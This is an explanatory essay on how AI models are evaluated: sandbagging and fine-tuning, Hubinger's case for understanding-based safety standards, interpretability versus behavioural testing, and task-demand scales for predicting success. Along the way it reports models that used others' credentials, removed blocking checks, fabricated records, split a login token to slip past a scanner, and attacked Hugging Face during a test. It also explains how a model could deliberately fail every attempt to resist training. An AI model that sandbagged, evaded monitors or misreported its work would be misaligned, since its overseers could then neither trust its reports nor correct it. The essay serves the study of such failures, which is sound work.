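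Fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to hold back on a test, because training should remove behaviour that lowers the score. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does. If a model deliberately fails all 16 attempts at a task, no attempt scores above the average, so there is nothing to reward. Training on worked examples avoids this problem because the model doesn't choose the examples. To resist that training, the model would have to predict and control how it is altered, which Hubinger expects to remain very difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

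His most reliable method needs people who can produce correct examples. For the highest thresholds, such as designing a novel weapon, hardly anyone may be able to produce them, and doing so would be dangerous. He suggests starting with weaker examples and continuing with reinforcement learning, which again depends on the model not holding back.

Neither kind of fine-tuning helps much in testing conduct, because training a model to do something doesn't show whether it would have done it anyway. Hubinger hoped that research into models' internal workings would fill this gap, but said that nobody yet knew how to measure such understanding reliably. In 2023 he thought filling it could wait, since models were mostly too weak to cause a catastrophe. That view is harder to defend for hacking now that OpenAI has placed Astra above its highest threshold.

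### What imperfect tests still achieve

The tests are still useful, because a developer doesn't need certainty to take precautions. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people obtain biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required for that risk, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the preliminary results for Astra, together with the attack on Hugging Face, added urgency to the company's work on monitoring and containment.

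Tests can also find misconduct that nobody listed in advance, if the testers are free to search for it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. After the long-horizon incidents, OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests built from real failures made it behave more safely in use.

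Safeguards added because tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability may also block legitimate work. Safety then depends on how well the safeguards hold, which also needs testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working on Astra, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers meant to detect misuse, so the real chance should be lower. Estimating it would require attacking all the defences together.

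## Whether test scores can stand in for understanding

A developer whose model passes every test may still be unable to explain why. How much this matters depends on whether understanding a model means predicting what it will do on new tasks, explaining its behaviour by what happens inside it, or knowing how training produced that behaviour.

A person can have one of these without the others. Suppose a model fixes bugs well in Python but badly in Fortran, a much older language. A tester who has tried many languages predicts that the model will struggle with other rare ones. A researcher who studies the model's internal workings finds that it handles Fortran lists with components it learned for Python, which numbers list items from 0, while Fortran normally starts at 1. An engineer on the training team knows that the training data contained hardly any Fortran. Each could be right without knowing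 what the other two know.

### What more benchmarks could supply

More benchmarks help most with prediction. If the tester adds ten languages, her guess about the next one should improve. But an average score does little to predict the result on a single task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Someone who knew only that figure would have to give the model the same 79.8% chance of solving every problem, however easy or hard it looked.

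Tests can also rule out some explanations of how a model works, though they rarely leave only one. Suppose a model multiplies any two two-digit numbers correctly. It may have learned a method or memorised all 8,100 answers. Three-digit problems would distinguish the two, because the memorised answers wouldn't help. If the model passes, though, it might be multiplying digit by digit or rounding and then correcting. Both methods give the right answer, so to find out which one the model uses, a researcher has to look inside it or find problems on which the methods would make different mistakes.

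Scores reveal least about how training produced a behaviour. They can help if a developer trains two versions of a model that differ in one respect and tests both, but running more benchmarks on the original model can't replace that experiment. In a comment on his *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger suggests a demanding version, in which the developer must fix a failure only by removing training data. Adding examples of good behaviour can fix a failure without revealing its cause, but a successful removal would be real evidence that the developer knew what the model had learned from which data. Hubinger accepts that this is too expensive for the largest models, because the developer would have to retrain them.

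### The case for requiring understanding

Hubinger worries most about a model that deliberately deceives its testers. To catch it, the testers have to outwit a capable adversary, while a developer who prevents deception from arising in training may never face one. He fears that regulators will settle on a standard based only on outside testing. Companies that met it would count as safe, and getting them to work on the problem of deception could become almost impossible.

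He would evaluate the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understood what kind of model it had and why training had produced it, and the requirement would get stricter as the model became more capable. Ordinary tests would measure the model's capabilities, and red-teaming would continue.

Nobody knows what such a demonstration would look like, which Hubinger calls "obviously a major blocker" for his proposal. He wants a standard that accepts any method of understanding a model, not just interpretability, and that is strict enough to catch dangerous failures. He isn't sure that anyone has yet understood a model well enough to meet such a standard.

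He considers several existing methods and finds none sufficient. In causal scrubbing, researchers state which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, scramble the others and check whether the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by claiming that every part matters, leaving nothing to scramble. A reply to his post says that Redwood Research was trying to close this loophole by penalising large explanations and having an adversary look for important parts an explanation had left out.

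Auditing games, in which researchers use their tools to tell models apart, test the tools more than anyone's understanding of a particular model. Prediction looks more promising as a test of understanding, but a developer could forecast a model's behaviour well without any insight into it, by training a similar model and watching what it does. A method that predicts ordinary behaviour might also fail in the rare situation in which a deceptive model would act.

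The problem extends beyond Hubinger's proposal. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* says the center's researchers lack "an adequate notion of 'explanation'". Their example is a model that simulates physics and has learned that a diamond left in a room will probably still be there a moment later. They don't expect anyone to prove this from the numbers inside the model, so they are looking for a kind of explanation that is weaker than a proof.

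Hubinger also suggests an easier standard for use if AI develops slowly enough. Developers would have to explain every failure after it happens. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain why its long-horizon model split a login token to get it past a scanner. The standard can't prevent the first failure of a new kind, which is a serious weakness if that failure is catastrophic, but it gives an auditor something definite to check.

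Another objection to relying on scores applies even when there is no deception. Designers can try to fix saturation, poor proxies and gaming, but even a flawless benchmark would report only how well a model did, not how it succeeded or under what conditions. On this view, treating the score as understanding is a category mistake. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, a perfect score from stolen answers would have looked the same as one from skill.

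This objection is a good argument against relying on scores alone, but a weaker one against testing. Investigators can often learn how a model got its score by reading what it did and wrote, without examining its internal workings. Interviews with participants in an uplift study could show why a chatbot failed to help them. Richer evidence about behaviour would therefore answer most of this objection. Testers need evidence about a model's internal workings when two explanations fit all the behaviour they can observe and the difference between them matters.

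### The case for relying on tests

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI* argues that demanding explanations of AI's internal workings is a double standard. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully knowing how they work. Employers put people in charge of dangerous equipment based on their performance, without requiring brain scans.

The comparison with drugs is limited. A drug trial is informative about future patients because their bodies resemble the participants' bodies and the drug stays the same. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and customers use them for tasks that nobody tested. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which a drug can't do. The comparison with people is closer, since people also behave differently when watched. But employers have a lifetime's experience of other people and can rely on the law if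 an employee misbehaves.

In other ways, models are easier to test than people. *Giving AIs safe motivations* emphasises how powerful studying AI behaviour could be, especially with plenty of AI labour. Testers can put the same question to a thousand copies of a model that can't communicate with each other and look for inconsistencies in their answers. They can also rewrite the model's reasoning halfway through a task so that it rules out being in a test, and see what the model does next.

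Interpretability is also unlikely to detect deception reliably. The usual argument for it is that a clever model can control what it says much more easily than what happens inside it. That may be true, but the argument faults behavioural tests for being unreliable when interpretability is unreliable too. Models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many concepts, and the tools for separating them make errors. If researchers find no signs of deception, the model may be honest or the tool may have missed something. Without a breakthrough, neither approach seems likely to provide near-certainty about a system far more intelligent than its testers.

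Two unreliable methods can be much better than one if they fail in different cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and internal inspection misses 40%. If the misses are independent, only 8% of deceptive models escape both. If inspection misses every model that the tests miss, the combined figure stays at 20%, and inspection adds only false alarms. So the value of interpretability to a safety team depends less on its error rate than on whether it catches deceptive models that the tests miss.

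Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful. He answers the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand by noting that people designed them, that they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists persevere with much less convenient systems. He also disputes the charge that the field is useless, pointing to improvements it has already led to. For example, researchers discovered "induction heads", components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and used the discovery to design better versions of another kind of language model.

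On safety, though, Potts concedes that he has no success story. His example is the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problem showed up in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to a particular circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

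The GPT-4o case suggests that a developer can learn enough about how training caused a behaviour to correct it without knowing how the model produces it internally. But flattery is easy to see once users complain. It is much less clear that the same approach would work for a behaviour the model was hiding.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Tests can supply even predictive understanding only if they record more about each task than whether the model passed. Zhou and colleagues rate what each task demands on 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. The researchers also record the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

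OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks. Five people had rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good.

The researchers then ran 15 models on the tasks and estimated each model's ability on each scale. To estimate knowledge of natural science at level 3, for example, they used only level 3 tasks on which no other demand was above 3, so that failures were less likely to have another cause. They did this at every level and fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates, much like the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If the curve had a slope of 1.2, a value chosen here for illustration, the model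 would solve 83% of level 3 tasks and 30% of level 5 tasks.

Unlike an average score, this estimate doesn't depend much on the mix of tasks. Llama averaged 62% on the natural science tasks. If a tester repeated the level 5 tasks 500 times, that average would fall below 40%, but the curve and the ability estimate of 4.3 would stay the same. Unlike a general factor, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

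Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on the school maths benchmark GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its ability levels in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while OlymMATH Hard demands about 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored only 59.1% on GPQA, a science benchmark with lower reasoning demands than OlymMATH Easy, because GPQA also requires a lot of specialist knowledge.

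The ratings are also useful for checking construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it claims to. Zhou and colleagues require a benchmark to have a wide range of demands on the abilities it claims to measure (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and low demands on everything else (means below 2). None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. For instance, the questions in a civil service exam that claims to test logical reasoning varied more in how much applied and social science they required than in how much logical reasoning. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and stricter or looser ones would change which benchmarks pass.

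The researchers trained a separate program for each model to forecast its chance of success on a task from the task's 19 numbers. They compared these programs with a version of Llama that they had trained to forecast success from the text of the question. They measured accuracy by AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a task the model solved gets a higher forecast than a task it failed, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error is the typical gap between forecast and actual success rates.

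| Tasks to predict | AUROC from ratings | AUROC from Llama | Calibration error from ratings | Calibration error from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same mix as the training tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Of a kind absent from training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

On benchmarks absent from training, forecasts based on the ratings had an AUROC of 0.75 and a calibration error of 0.04, and the rival methods did much worse. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* notes that on new kinds of task, the clear advantage over Llama is in calibration, while the gain in AUROC is marginal. Once the tasks have ratings, training a forecaster for one model takes 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for Llama.

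An AUROC of 0.75 means the forecaster ranks a solved task above a failed one three times out of four. That could be very useful for choosing which of several models should handle each customer's question, but it is much too low for ruling out a single disastrous failure. The preprint also reports that accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Since the leading models now reason at length, the method may work less well on them than the averages suggest.

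Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in the tasks. Few tasks were at level 5 or above, and the best models still solved a good share of those. The researchers expect that covering the combinations of demands more fully would make predictions for new benchmarks as accurate as those for familiar ones. If they are right, more benchmarks could improve predictive understanding if they are designed to fill those gaps. Adding more tasks with familiar demands would help less, and *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings of task demands to pick smaller test sets. The preprint found that six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set.

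Ability estimates for the strongest models are also uncertain. The curve has to reach zero somewhere, so the researchers add an artificial point of 0% success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. Estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on this assumption.

The study describes its profiles as causal explanations, which seems too strong. Saying "The model failed because the task demands 5 and its ability is 4.3" is like saying that someone can't lift 100 kg because her limit is 80. Knowing her limit helps predict what else she can lift, but it reveals nothing about her muscles. The scales also don't cover what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people, though Zhou and colleagues invite others to add such scales.

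### Using interpretability as a test

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, would supplement behavioural tests with evidence of how a model works internally, because two models can behave identically on a test while one reasons soundly and the other relies on shortcuts that fail when conditions change. But they would accept a claim about a model's internal workings as an evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An experiment must be able to prove the claim wrong, other runs and slightly different inputs must point to the same mechanism, and the claim must predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

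They judge that no common family of methods currently meets all three.

| Method | How it works | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Split a model's internal activity into many features that researchers can label | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Make a model decide by way of concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
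| Attention maps | Show which parts of the input a model gives most weight | No | No | No |
| Probes | Train a small program to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues use a hypothetical translation model to show why the requirements matter. The model turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", and researchers find a neuron that is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in their examples is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either the profession or maleness. Only the first would be evidence of bias. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish these possibilities, so the researchers need new test cases even after they have found the neuron.

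Real methods have similar problems. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used chat-style text to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text. A safety team that used it to check for refusals outside a chat could have been badly misled.

Research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, shows how interpreting a model can change what researchers conclude from its test scores. In 2018 researchers found that models could often get the answer right from only one of the two sentences, because the datasets contained accidental clues. High scores on the usual two-sentence task therefore seemed to come from a shortcut. In 2022 Srikanth and Rudinger showed that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily use that shortcut.

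This evidence is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what a model would do if its input were different. Suppose a test pairs "Children are playing in the park" with "Nobody is outside", and "nobody" usually signals a contradiction in the dataset. A researcher changes the first sentence to "Everyone stayed indoors". A model that relies on the word "nobody" will still answer "contradiction", while one that reads both sentences will change its answer. This is good evidence about how a model reaches its answers, but it comes from inputs and outputs, so it supports careful test design at least as much as it supports looking inside the model. Anthropic's estimate of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 is closer to what Lee and colleagues want, because it came from the model's internal activity and gave readers a reason to distrust good results in tests of conduct.

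Claims about internal mechanisms, like claims based on benchmarks, can go beyond their evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used several AI models to compare up to 186 interpretability claims with the methods behind them. Depending on the rater, 34.4% to 50.5% of the claims were stronger than the method could support. A typical overclaim is to call something "the" circuit for a behaviour without checking whether another would explain it equally well. The raters agreed only moderately (0.52 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact share is uncertain.

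*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a check on such claims. Researchers list every combination of analytic choices that a competent person could defend, run all of them, and calculate

π* = max n_c/N,

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to conclusion c. So π* is the share that supports the most common conclusion. If 130 of 200 analyses identify the same circuit, π* is 65%. With a tolerance of 10%, a regulator would require at least 90% and reject the claim. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which analysis was correct. The paper argues that circuit-level evidence doesn't survive this kind of variation, but it studied only one model on one task.

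Analyses could all agree on something that predicts nothing, so their agreement doesn't show that internal evidence is useful. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI* proposes a benchmark that would compare how well interpretability methods forecast a model's behaviour in four increasingly difficult settings. In a pilot with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a probe of the model's internal activity did no better than chance in unfamiliar conditions. Its Brier score, a measure of squared forecasting error where lower is better, was 0.501, while forecasts from behavioural features scored 0.104.

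Results from one simple probe on one small model are weak evidence of what better tools could do with a large one. A more useful experiment would add internal evidence to behavioural forecasts like those of Zhou and colleagues and check whether the forecasts for new benchmarks improved. An improvement would show that the internal evidence provided information the tests had missed. It still wouldn't answer Hubinger's objection, because researchers can check forecasts only in situations they can create, and a deceptive model might wait for a situation they can't create.
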